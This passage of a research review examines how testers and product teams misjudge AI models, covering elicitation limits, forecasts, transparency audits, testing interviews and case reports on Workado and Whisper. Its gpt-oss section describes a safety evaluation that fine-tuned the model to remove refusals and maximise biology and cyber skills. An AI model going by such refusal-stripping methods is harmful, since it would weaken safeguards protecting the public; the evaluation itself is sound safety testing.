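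Professional testers also miss some of what models can do. AISI says it may underestimate models because it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't use as much computation as possible and doesn't always build a scaffold for the task. These limits matter most when the tester wants to know what a determined attacker could achieve.

A downstream developer usually has less time and expertise than AISI. It might paste one transcript into a chatbot, type a sentence of instructions and get a poor note. That result shows little about how well the model would do with the patient's records, a few good examples and a second pass to check the doses, but the developer may still drop the idea. The mistake is hard to discover later because there is no product for users to complain about.

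More elicitation in testing can instead lead a buyer to overestimate a model if the buyer's product runs on much less computation, as with the reasoning-effort settings that Kelly and colleagues compared. AISI therefore recommends publishing a curve of scores at each level of computation. A buyer could then find the score for the amount it intends to pay for, but would still have to test the model with its own instructions and data.

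### The worst that others could make of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to anticipate later modifications when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Because the model was open-weight, others could train it further, and OpenAI could not take it back. Testing only the released version would have shown how often it refused dangerous requests, but not what it could do after someone removed the refusals.

Wallace and colleagues therefore took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using 264 practice exercises in which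 the model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

The question was whether the modified model would reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The training substantially raised several biology scores. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

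Training the model for cybersecurity achieved little. Scores on the hardest exercises rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, the model completed no tasks unless the researchers gave it hints. Other methods, including training on another model's successful attempts, added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

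On most of OpenAI's own tests, the modified model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This is much better evidence about misuse than a refusal test, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, and that an attacker might gain more by putting back the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The researchers also used the elicitation methods of mid-2025, and people can still download the weights and apply newer methods.

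The comparison with rival open-weight models is more cautious, because the researchers set gpt-oss at its most dangerous against rivals they had not fine-tuned. Even so, gpt-oss had only a small lead in biology. OpenAI had an interest in finding its own model safe to release, but not fine-tuning the rivals worked against that interest.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Most companies fine-tune for ordinary reasons, but the training can also change behaviour they did not intend to change. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. If the note-taking company trains a model on thousands of good clinic notes and then tests only the notes, it could see a clear improvement and miss that the model has become more likely to give dangerous advice. It would then underestimate what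 the model will do, and if it relies on the provider's safety results from before the fine-tuning, it would overestimate how safe the model is.

Fine-tuning for a legitimate purpose can also add dangerous skills, as Williams and colleagues warned. Providers can remove hazardous material from the original training data, but the protection may not last. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data for gpt-oss and found this made no substantial difference to its biology scores. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective for open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

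### Judgements that go stale

A careful judgement of one model can soon be too low for the models that replace it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI progress than most of its members. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

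AI researchers and forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Most forecasters expected models to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. By Todd's account, the leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated progress, and only slightly.

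Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would continue, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. Todd also says it was a mistake to expect scores to rise by a fixed number of points, because when a benchmark is new, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

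Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a separate survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. The survey's median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 points too low. The median forecaster in that survey expected more by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026. Todd's other forecasts were also mixed. Three of the five formal ones fell within the ranges Todd had given, and Todd correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth.

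Someone who is bad at predicting future models could still measure accurately how many doses today's app gets right. But a company that rejected a model in 2025 and has not tested one since is implicitly forecasting that nothing important has changed. Even people who work closely with the technology can forecast badly. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes making predictions on January 14, 2026 and finding a month later that the ones about software engineering were much too conservative.

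### The capability overhang

AI companies have also written about underestimation. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) argues that there is a growing gap between what AI tools can do and what the typical user does with them, which it calls a *capability overhang*. Its main evidence is the number of tokens that ChatGPT generates while reasoning about people's requests. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many of these tokens as the median user. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

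These figures compare users with one another, not with what the model could do for them. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe would gain nothing from seven times as much reasoning. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the limit of what AI tools can do. The subscribers are also self-selected. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, perhaps because people there buy an expensive subscription only if they intend to use it heavily.

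OpenAI also reports that 19% of active users on its plan for large organisations had never used data analysis, and 14% had never used reasoning. Some of them surely missed something useful, but others may have had no data to analyse. In a survey of 9,000 workers, those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but workers whose jobs suit AI would probably use more features and save more time anyway. The experiments by METR and by Yu and colleagues also give reason to distrust people's estimates of time saved.

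News coverage sometimes claimed more than the data showed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI report reveals a 6x productivity gap* reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI's business customers sent six times as many messages as the median employee. Those users are not necessarily six times as productive, and some may be sending more messages because they are struggling to get a usable answer.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the claim. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that greater use would mainly benefit OpenAI, and that the company treats heavy use of reasoning as productivity. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* equates seven times the "thinking power" with seven times the computing power, which is what the company sells. Subscribers on a flat monthly fee don't pay more when they use more, but downstream developers usually pay for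 each call. OpenAI's remedies for the overhang include training courses, start-up programmes and partnerships with governments, which could all bring it more customers.

The claim may still be right. The experiments with larger token limits and better scaffolds are stronger evidence for it than the ChatGPT data, because they compare what the same model achieves in ordinary and better set-ups. They don't show how much of the difference would be worth paying for in a particular business. OpenAI cites a Dutch doctor who built custom chatbots to draft replies to patients from national guidelines and estimates that they save a third of her time. Another clinic could try this, but it would need to time the checking as well as the drafting, and count the mistakes in the replies it sends.

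## What downstream teams are told and how they test: interviews, surveys and document audits

Whether a developer misjudges a model depends partly on what the provider has published about it and partly on how the developer tests it. Researchers have audited providers' documents and interviewed and surveyed people who build AI products.

### What providers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual audit of how much companies tell the public about their *foundation models*, the large models that others build products on. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing and other resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. A company earns a point for each item it discloses in enough detail.

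Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute or clarify the results, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed the questions. Only nine stayed the same and 55 are new. The researchers adapted the rest from old questions and made some of them stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. The mix of companies also changed, and so did how the researchers got their information. In 2024 all 14 companies reported on themselves. In 2025 some didn't, and they scored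 about half as high as those that did.

Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, but they too were asked different questions from the year before. Individual items that companies no longer disclose are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said it does not publicly disclose how it handles versions of its newer Nova models, which leaves customers with less information about when to repeat their tests.

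These are some of the 2025 results:

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered during development | 9 |
| The capabilities it specifically trained for | 7 |
| Results of risk tests | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
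| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

A note-taking company choosing a model will therefore almost always find test scores, but can rarely repeat the tests. It also can't find out how many of the test questions were in the training data. A model that was trained on a question may have memorised the answer, and its score would then overstate how well it will do on new questions.

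Wan and colleagues merged the index's limitations category with risks and trustworthiness. Companies earned 32% of the available points in the merged category, compared with 40% for capabilities. They suggest the scores differ because capability results help sell a model, while published risk results could help a customer sue.

Companies did better on help for downstream developers, such as protection against attacks and instructions for responsible use, with an average of 75%. They averaged only 25% on data about how people use the models. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, said they lack this data because their customers don't share it with them. The accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues describe therefore also limits what providers can see.

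The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while OpenAI scored 35. Wan and colleagues think business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. But a developer that builds on one of the best-known models usually has less public information.

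The index measures what companies publish, so it can miss information that they give customers privately under a contract or record only because the law requires it. It also doesn't measure whether the published information is correct or whether anyone reads it.

### Why model documentation stays vague

People who write model documentation can explain some of these gaps. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who publish models on Hugging Face or GitHub, where anyone can download them. Most had fine-tuned a model that somebody else had trained, so they were both downstream developers and suppliers. Nine interviewees also let the researchers study their documentation.

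The developers often published general benchmark results because they had nothing better. One developer who made models for writing stories couldn't find a good benchmark for storytelling, and left scores out because nobody needs a story-writing model to pass a mathematics test. Others used general scores as "proxy metrics". One of them didn't fully trust leaderboards, but thought they would at least show users whether a model was very bad or good. The documentation often gave percentages with little explanation of what the tests measured or what the results meant for a particular use.

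Convenience also influenced what developers measured. One developer tested an image model for bias with a well-known set of face photographs because the test was easy to run and other people used it. It did not test for *hallucinations* (false statements that a model presents as fact) because few companies reported them. A customer who sees a bias score but no hallucination score might assume that hallucinations are not a problem, when nobody has measured them.

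Another developer complained that competitors pick the most flattering figures. IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, can be scored strictly or loosely, and some competitors published only the loose score.

Intended uses are vague partly because the models can do so many things. One developer had found it easy to say what an earlier model, which detected empathy in text, was for, but found this impossible with a general language model. Developers also can't see how people use a model after downloading it. Some worried that describing proper uses would make them responsible for improper ones. One team pasted the same disclaimer into the documentation of every model it released.

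The developers had little to gain from being more thorough. Two whose teams had written carefully about bias and limitations said users showed hardly any interest in those sections. Another said users skip the documentation and ask for recommendations on the chat service Discord. Some developers also gave commercial reasons. One asked why anyone would want to share their model's weaknesses, and another thought bias or hallucinations could be measured but said their company was putting efficiency first.

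One team, which had help from its organisation's ethics staff, published more informative documentation, including measurements of bias and the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. A developer who worked on both open models and models for particular customers tested the customers' models much more thoroughly, because the customers wanted proof that the models worked in critical cases. For the open models, this developer published standard benchmark results and told users to test again in their own setting. That is good advice, but many users will have less expertise than the developer.

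The developers volunteered for a study about documentation, and Tang and colleagues think these volunteers may care about it more than most developers do. Typical documentation could therefore be even vaguer. The 17 interviews can't show how common any of these reasons are.

### Leaving the problem to someone else in the chain

Several of Tang and colleagues' interviewees thought that someone else should do the checking. One did not report bias because the training data was public, and guessed that other people might be evaluating it. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, had found a similar pattern in interviews with 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Under responsible AI guidelines, engineers are expected to consider how their systems might do harm, but the interviewees often felt that they lacked both the power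 and the ability to do this, or that it was not their job.

Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to how engineers build AI systems from modules that pass through many hands before they become a product. In Cen and colleagues' summary of the finding, people take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

The engineers were not necessarily making excuses, because they may know little about the parts of the chain they don't control, as Widder notes in an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But dividing the work can lead to misjudgement even when each party's view is reasonable. In the clinic example, the provider might assume that anyone building a medical product will check the doses, while the note-taking company might assume that such a well-known model must already have passed medical tests. Both then overestimate the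 app because each relies on checks that the other hasn't done.

Widder and Nafus first released their paper in September 2022, before ChatGPT and most of today's products existed. Tang and colleagues think general-purpose models have made the problem worse. A developer of software that recognises objects in surveillance video can foresee how customers will use it, while a developer of a general language model can more easily argue that its uses are impossible to predict.

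### How product teams test

Even excellent documentation would not show a company how well its own product works. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 to learn how companies find this out. Most of them built products on rented models. Their employers ranged in size from fewer than five people to more than 500, and their products included legal research tools, voice controls for cars and a system that turns clinical conversations into reports. The engineer who worked on the clinical system said one wrong word could negate an entire report.

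Van der Maden and colleagues identified ten practices:

| Practice | People who described it |
|---|---|
| Trying the product informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Turning vague qualities into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing measures that are easy to act on or explain | 14 |
| Turning one-off tests into reusable ones | 11 |
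| Agreeing with colleagues on what to test | 13 |
| Recording methods for later projects | 6 |
| Persuading the company to pay for testing | 10 |

In a *vibe check*, someone types in some requests, reads the answers and forms an impression of the model. Some people did this carefully. The designer of a creative-writing assistant tried similar prompts for different characters, checked whether the answers sounded like a real person, and recorded marks in a large spreadsheet. A data scientist who worked on tools for law enforcement used informal trials to decide what to look for, then generated many more answers with different models and settings and asked users to rate them.

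User feedback was the most common practice, but many people doubted the value of simple ratings. A thumbs-down on a legal research tool, for example, doesn't show which of several possible problems occurred. Watching people use a product can reveal more. One interviewee described sessions in which the engineers saw a bug but the user was delighted because the product had done just what they wanted. Engineers who judged the product only by their own expectations would have underestimated it.

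Teams made little use of published benchmarks. Several used leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but nobody ran a comprehensive benchmark suite on a finished product. One engineer called such tests "bordering on useless" for their purposes. Three people used a language model to grade their product's answers. Another rejected this approach because there was no way to trace how the grading model arrived at a grade.

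### Finding a fault without finding its cause

Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the *results-actionability gap*. Sometimes the result was too general. A young Black woman who tried a training chatbot said it seemed patronising. The team hadn't noticed this and accepted the criticism, but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its answers.

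A precise result can be just as hard to use if it doesn't show which part of the product failed. Many products use *retrieval*, in which software looks up documents and passes them to the model. If a clinic note contains the wrong dose, the app may have retrieved an old medication list, the instructions may have told the model to leave out too much, or the model may have misread a correct list. If the note-taking company blames the model when the list was out of date, it will underestimate the model and may pay for a more expensive one that still receives the old list.

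The company could check this by giving the model the correct list by hand and counting the wrong doses again. A system with more components needs more of these tests, and one interviewee described having to build a separate set of them to find the cause of a single problem. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording what happens.

This works only if the test is large enough. Suppose the app gets 25 doses in 100 wrong, and a new prompt lowers the true rate to 20 in 100. If the company tests each version on a different set of 100 notes, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, more than twice the size of the improvement, so the new prompt could easily look worse. With 1,000 notes for each version, the margin falls to less than four points. Using the same notes for both versions would also help, because differences between patients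 wouldn't affect the comparison. Parts of a product can also interact, as in Neumann and Singh's example of the mental-health chatbot, so changing them one at a time can miss a fault that only a particular combination causes.

Some teams collected results without deciding how they would act on them. One team measured *groundedness*, whether an answer follows from the documents the software retrieved. When an interviewee asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if it scored badly, nobody answered. Another interviewee described companies that released products with known faults because the results had arrived too late. Those companies had not overestimated their products, and better information about the model would not have stopped them.

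### Testing at Microsoft and other companies

Large companies have many of the same difficulties. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied product teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and a survey. They emailed 12,878 people and received 332 responses, of which 182 concerned work with language models. These are some of the problems that respondents reported:

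| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Testing takes manual effort | 76.6% |
| Using language models to grade answers is unreliable | 65.6% |
| Measures from before release differ greatly from those in use | 49.7% |
| Teams choose measures ad hoc | 46.5% |
| Teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms, or use them inconsistently | 36.3% |

Van der Maden and colleagues cite the last figure as the share of teams that have proper evaluation mechanisms, but Nahar and colleagues list it beside the complaint that many teams lack them. Van der Maden and colleagues also cite the 76.6% as the share of effort that goes into manual testing, but it is the share of respondents who reported manual effort. The response rate was below 3%, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for Microsoft as a whole, let alone for smaller companies.

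The interviews give a better idea of how engineers come to misjudge their products. Engineers are used to *unit tests*, small checks of ordinary software that should all pass. One interviewee said colleagues treat a benchmark the same way and are alarmed by 63 failures, when the failures only show where the system's limits are. An engineer with that expectation could reject a useful model. Another interviewee described three layers of protection against inappropriate answers: the model's own training, the written instructions, and a filter on what goes in and comes out. Nahar and colleagues regard only the filter as a real safeguard. Someone who counts all three will probably overestimate how safe the product is.

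Privacy rules can also prevent teams from learning about mistakes. Microsoft's developers generally can't read the answers that commercial customers receive. Many teams therefore rely on indirect signs, such as whether customers keep the text the model wrote or how often the model apologises. If a doctor kept a draft without noticing that it gave the wrong dose, the draft would count as a success.

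Just over half of the respondents (50.6%) had used language models to grade answers, and most of them found it at least somewhat useful. But Nahar and colleagues saw teams use this method where an exact check would have been better, such as testing whether code follows the rules of its programming language. Only 29.6% ran automated tests on a schedule. Such tests would help a team notice when an update changes how its product behaves. All the interviewed teams released new features to a small group first, which revealed at least some mistakes before most customers saw them.

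Smaller surveys of other companies found similar problems. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports that 63% of 27 AI product companies had little confidence in whether model updates improved their products. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging them, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams it studied in detail had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and *A/B tests*, in which different users receive different versions of a product. In its wider survey, only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative, such as existing software or a person doing the work. Without that comparison, teams may know how often their agent succeeds but not whether it does better than the alternative.

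### When a model feels different from its scores

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them AI experts or other technical workers. Of these, 82% had tested models informally, and 86% had at some point come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

The 86% figure is weak evidence of how often scores mislead people, because respondents could answer yes after a single such experience in several years. The question also didn't distinguish between models that felt better than their scores and models that felt worse. And the researchers recruited through social media, where people who enjoy comparing models were probably more likely to respond.

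Itzhak and colleagues then tested one possible reason for the mismatch, that people ask different questions and want different things from the answers. They took 200 programming problems from two benchmarks and invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced programmer. A language model rewrote each problem as each user might have asked it. Other language models compared two answers from the user's point of view, on qualities such as clarity. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without tailoring them to any user.

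The table shows how often the judges preferred GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

| Invented user | Original problem | Rewritten for the user | Only reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| Researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
| Advanced | 91% | 58% | 93% |

With the original problems, the smaller model won almost every time for the beginner and lost almost every time for the advanced programmer, so changing the criteria alone changed the winner. Rewriting the problem for the beginner reversed the result again. Rewording without other changes made almost no difference, which suggests that the personal details in the prompts caused that reversal.

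A developer could therefore choose the wrong model by using somebody else's prompts, even if it judged the answers by its own criteria. But no real beginners took part, and they might have preferred different answers. Both competing models were also among the judges, and Nahar and colleagues cite research showing that a model may rate an answer highly because it would probably have written the same thing itself. The preferences also don't measure correctness, which Itzhak and colleagues scored separately by running the code. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking can depend on who is asking, but weaker evidence about which model a particular group would choose.

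### Is informal testing a mistake?

Nahar and colleagues describe manual testing as common but slow and inefficient, and report that some teams avoid automation to save time and later regret it. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal testing is often a necessary adaptation to how language models work. A general-purpose model comes with no test for a company's particular product. People can reasonably disagree about what a good answer is, and a low score may not show what to fix. New testing tools also take time to learn. Van der Maden and colleagues would rather help teams make their informal checks more systematic than replace those checks.

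Their argument is convincing for qualities such as tone. No automatic test would have shown the team that its chatbot seemed patronising, because nobody had thought to test for it. METR's study of AI-written code also supports the value of human judgement, since experienced maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the automatic tests. But they reviewed hundreds of changes blind, which is far more systematic than a vibe check.

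The argument is weaker for errors on questions that have a right answer, such as what dose to record. If 5% of notes contain a wrong dose, someone who reads ten notes has a 60% chance of seeing none. Even if all ten notes are correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. The reader would need about 60 notes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. A small trial can also make a model look worse than it is. A company that rejects any model after a single wrong dose in ten notes has a 40% chance of rejecting one that gets the dose right in 95% of notes.

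Reading more notes helps only if the reader recognises the mistakes. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 92% of respondents named correctness among the qualities they judge, but participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Subject experts should do better, so the 15 interviewees who worked with them have good reason to continue. Informal checks are also hard to repeat when the provider updates the model, because nobody has recorded exactly what they tried.

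A sensible compromise is to use informal trials to find out what kinds of mistakes a product makes, then count the serious ones in a larger sample. Some of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed already worked this way, and others wanted to but had not managed it.

These interviews and surveys can't show whether informal testing leads teams to overestimate their products, because the researchers did not compare what teams believed with how often their products failed. People described their own work, and van der Maden and colleagues note that they didn't observe any of it. They also recruited through professional networks and industry events, so they may have missed teams that had given up on formal testing. An interviewee who calls vibe checks "irreplaceable" may be on a team that does them very well, or on one that doesn't notice the failures they miss.

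To find out whether informal testing leads teams to overestimate models, researchers could ask teams to try a product informally and write down how often they expect it to fail, then count its failures in several hundred real cases. If most teams expected too few failures, informal testing would be a cause of overestimation. If about as many teams expected too many failures as too few, informal testing would be imprecise, and teams would be missing useful models as well as trusting bad ones.

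## Case reports: four deployments examined

A case report follows one product along the value chain, so it can connect what the provider published, what the downstream developer claimed and who suffered when the claim was wrong. The four cases here involve very different products:

| Product | Who trained the model | Who built the product | Who was exposed to its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector of AI-written text | Two students in Norway | Workado | Subscribers, and people whose writing they checked |
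| Medical transcription | OpenAI | Nabla and other software firms | Patients |
| Kumma, a talking teddy bear | OpenAI, in the default setting | FoloToy | Children |
| Maven, a military targeting system | Reportedly Anthropic | Palantir | People near the targets |

Cases like these can't show how often developers misjudge models. Nobody counts the similar products that worked well, because a clinic whose notes are correct has nothing to report. Overestimation is also much more likely to become public than underestimation. Air Canada's chatbot became well known because a customer it had misinformed took the airline to a tribunal, and hospitals found the weaknesses of the Epic sepsis model when they compared its alerts with their records. A company that rejects a good model has no injured customers and often no record of the decision.

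Overestimation dominates the four cases, but this is not evidence that it is the more common error, because overestimates may be more likely to become public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 companies overestimate a model and 200 underestimate one. If one in ten overestimates and one in 200 underestimates become public, the public will hear of five overestimates and one underestimate, although underestimation was four times as common. The cases are more useful for showing how a misjudgement can happen.

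### Workado: a score from the wrong kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that marked each sentence of a text red, orange or green by how likely it was to be AI-written. Its customers were mainly marketers and other writers who wanted to know whether their copy would read as machine-made. A subscription cost $49 a month. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

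The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, investigated these claims. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in August 2025, Workado took a free model from Hugging Face that two Norwegian students had made for an undergraduate thesis, and did not build, train or fine-tune it. The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and named it an "academic detector".

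Sivesind and Winje, in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, describe the 12 detectors that came out of the thesis. The academic version of the type Workado used was 98.2% accurate on research abstracts. The students also tested the model on other kinds of text and published the results, which the FTC compared with Workado's claim:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy Workado advertised for all kinds of text | 98.3% |
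| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text the model detected | 53.2% |

The last two rows measure different things. The FTC's April 2025 announcement of the case gave 53% as the model's accuracy on general-purpose content, but in the complaint that figure covers only AI-written text. If both figures come from one test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the model must have classified about 96% of the human text correctly, and most of its errors were AI text labeled as human.

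The complaint compares the tool to a coin toss, which is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected. That marketer would see green sentences and publish text that another detector might flag. A teacher would worry more about false accusations. A coin toss would accuse half of all honest pupils, while on these figures the model would accuse about one in 25. However, the students had not tested the model on marketing copy or on text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4, so nobody knew how accurate it was on the material Workado's customers submitted.

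Workado could have ruled out 98% accuracy with a small test on 200 marketing texts written by people and 200 by chatbots. A test of that size would have measured an accuracy of around 75% to within about four percentage points. According to the complaint, the company ran no such test and relied on the students' result for academic text.

The FTC did not have to prove what Workado believed, because its charge covered claims that were either false or made without adequate evidence. Workado may have assumed that the highest score applied everywhere, or it may have known that it didn't. Misreading a score would not easily explain the false statement about training data. Workado could have confused one model with another, since the students' documentation describes all 12 detectors together and some of them were trained on Wikipedia, but none were trained on blog posts.

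If Workado believed its own advertising, it clearly overestimated the tool. Its customers probably did either way. The accountability horizon doesn't explain the error, because Workado was one step from the people who trained the model, and they had published its purpose and its poor results.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's 20-year *Decision and Order* bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep its test data and any records of how it prevented overlap between training and test data. It must also keep any records of why it considered the test data suitable for the expected uses, a requirement that directly addresses the mistake in this case.

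The company also had to email its subscribers about the settlement. The order requires no fine or refund, so any subscribers who paid because of the 98% claim bore that cost themselves. A later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

Customers may still have trouble checking a new claim. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) listed a requirement that Workado describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't include that provision, although one of its definitions still refers to the provision by name. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but the FTC declined because it thought the duty to hold sufficient evidence was adequate protection.

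### Whisper in medical transcription

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model that anyone could download, and described its accuracy in English as close to human level. In the documentation, OpenAI warned that Whisper could output words nobody had spoken and recommended against using it in high-risk settings.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invented text. In 2023 they ran more than 13,000 short recordings through it, including some of speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio.

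The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful and divided the harmful ones into three categories. Some described violence. Others made false associations, for example by adding a name, a relationship or a health condition, and others implied a false authority, for example by sounding like a video presenter addressing viewers. Inventions were more common in recordings with long silences, which put speakers with aphasia at greater risk.

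A 1% rate of invented text for short recordings can mean a much higher rate for whole consultations. If a consultation is as long as 100 of these recordings, and the errors occur independently, about 63% of consultations will contain at least one. This may help explain why people who transcribed longer audio reported far higher rates, such as the researcher described in Fortune (2024) who found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings.

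The study is weaker evidence about current medical products because it used research recordings, not consultations, and a 2023 version of Whisper. When Koenecke and colleagues later reran the recordings for which Whisper had invented text, it no longer did so for most of them. This suggests that Whisper improved, but rerunning only those recordings could not show whether it had started inventing text for others.

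Meanwhile, medical firms had built products on Whisper. According to Fortune, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used a tool from Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States. Nabla had fine-tuned Whisper on medical language, and it estimated that its tool had transcribed 7 million visits. The company said it knew Whisper could invent text and was addressing the problem. It also said clinicians had to edit and approve each note.

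Nabla deleted the original recordings, citing data safety. A doctor who doubted a sentence could check it only against memory, and nobody could later count the invented passages. Deleting recordings does protect patients' privacy, but a firm could still check its notes for accuracy by keeping the audio from a small sample of consenting patients.

OpenAI said it was continually studying how to reduce fabrications in Whisper's transcripts, but it had little power over firms that had already downloaded the model. One version of Whisper was downloaded more than 4.2 million times from Hugging Face in a single month, and Oracle and Microsoft offered the model through their cloud services. A hospital could therefore be several steps away from the document that advised against high-risk use, and could easily miss the warning.

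Many developers seem to have misjudged the kind of mistake Whisper makes. Fortune reports that most expect a transcription tool to misspell words or make similar errors. Whisper can also invent sentences, which can be harder to notice than misspellings because they can be fluent. A developer could therefore accurately estimate how many words Whisper gets wrong and still overestimate how safe it is to use in a clinic.

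It is less clear that Nabla overestimated the model, since the company knew about the fault and required clinicians to review the notes. Settling the question would require knowing how often Nabla expected its product to invent text and how often it did. A hospital that applied the 1% figure to Nabla's fine-tuned version might have underestimated that version. Any invented text that got past review would have affected patients, who had no part in choosing the tool. Without recordings, a later injury would be hard to trace to an invented sentence.

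More recently, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) tested two finished note-taking products. The study randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Nabla's tool, use a Microsoft tool or work as usual. Doctors with Nabla's tool spent about 10% less time on notes than doctors working as usual, while the Microsoft tool made no clear difference. Doctors reported that the tools occasionally produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

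The trial is good evidence that at least one of these products saves some time. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because doctors can report only the mistakes they notice. It also tested whole products, so it does not show how much the speech model and the software that summarised the transcript each contributed to any mistake.

### FoloToy's Kumma bear

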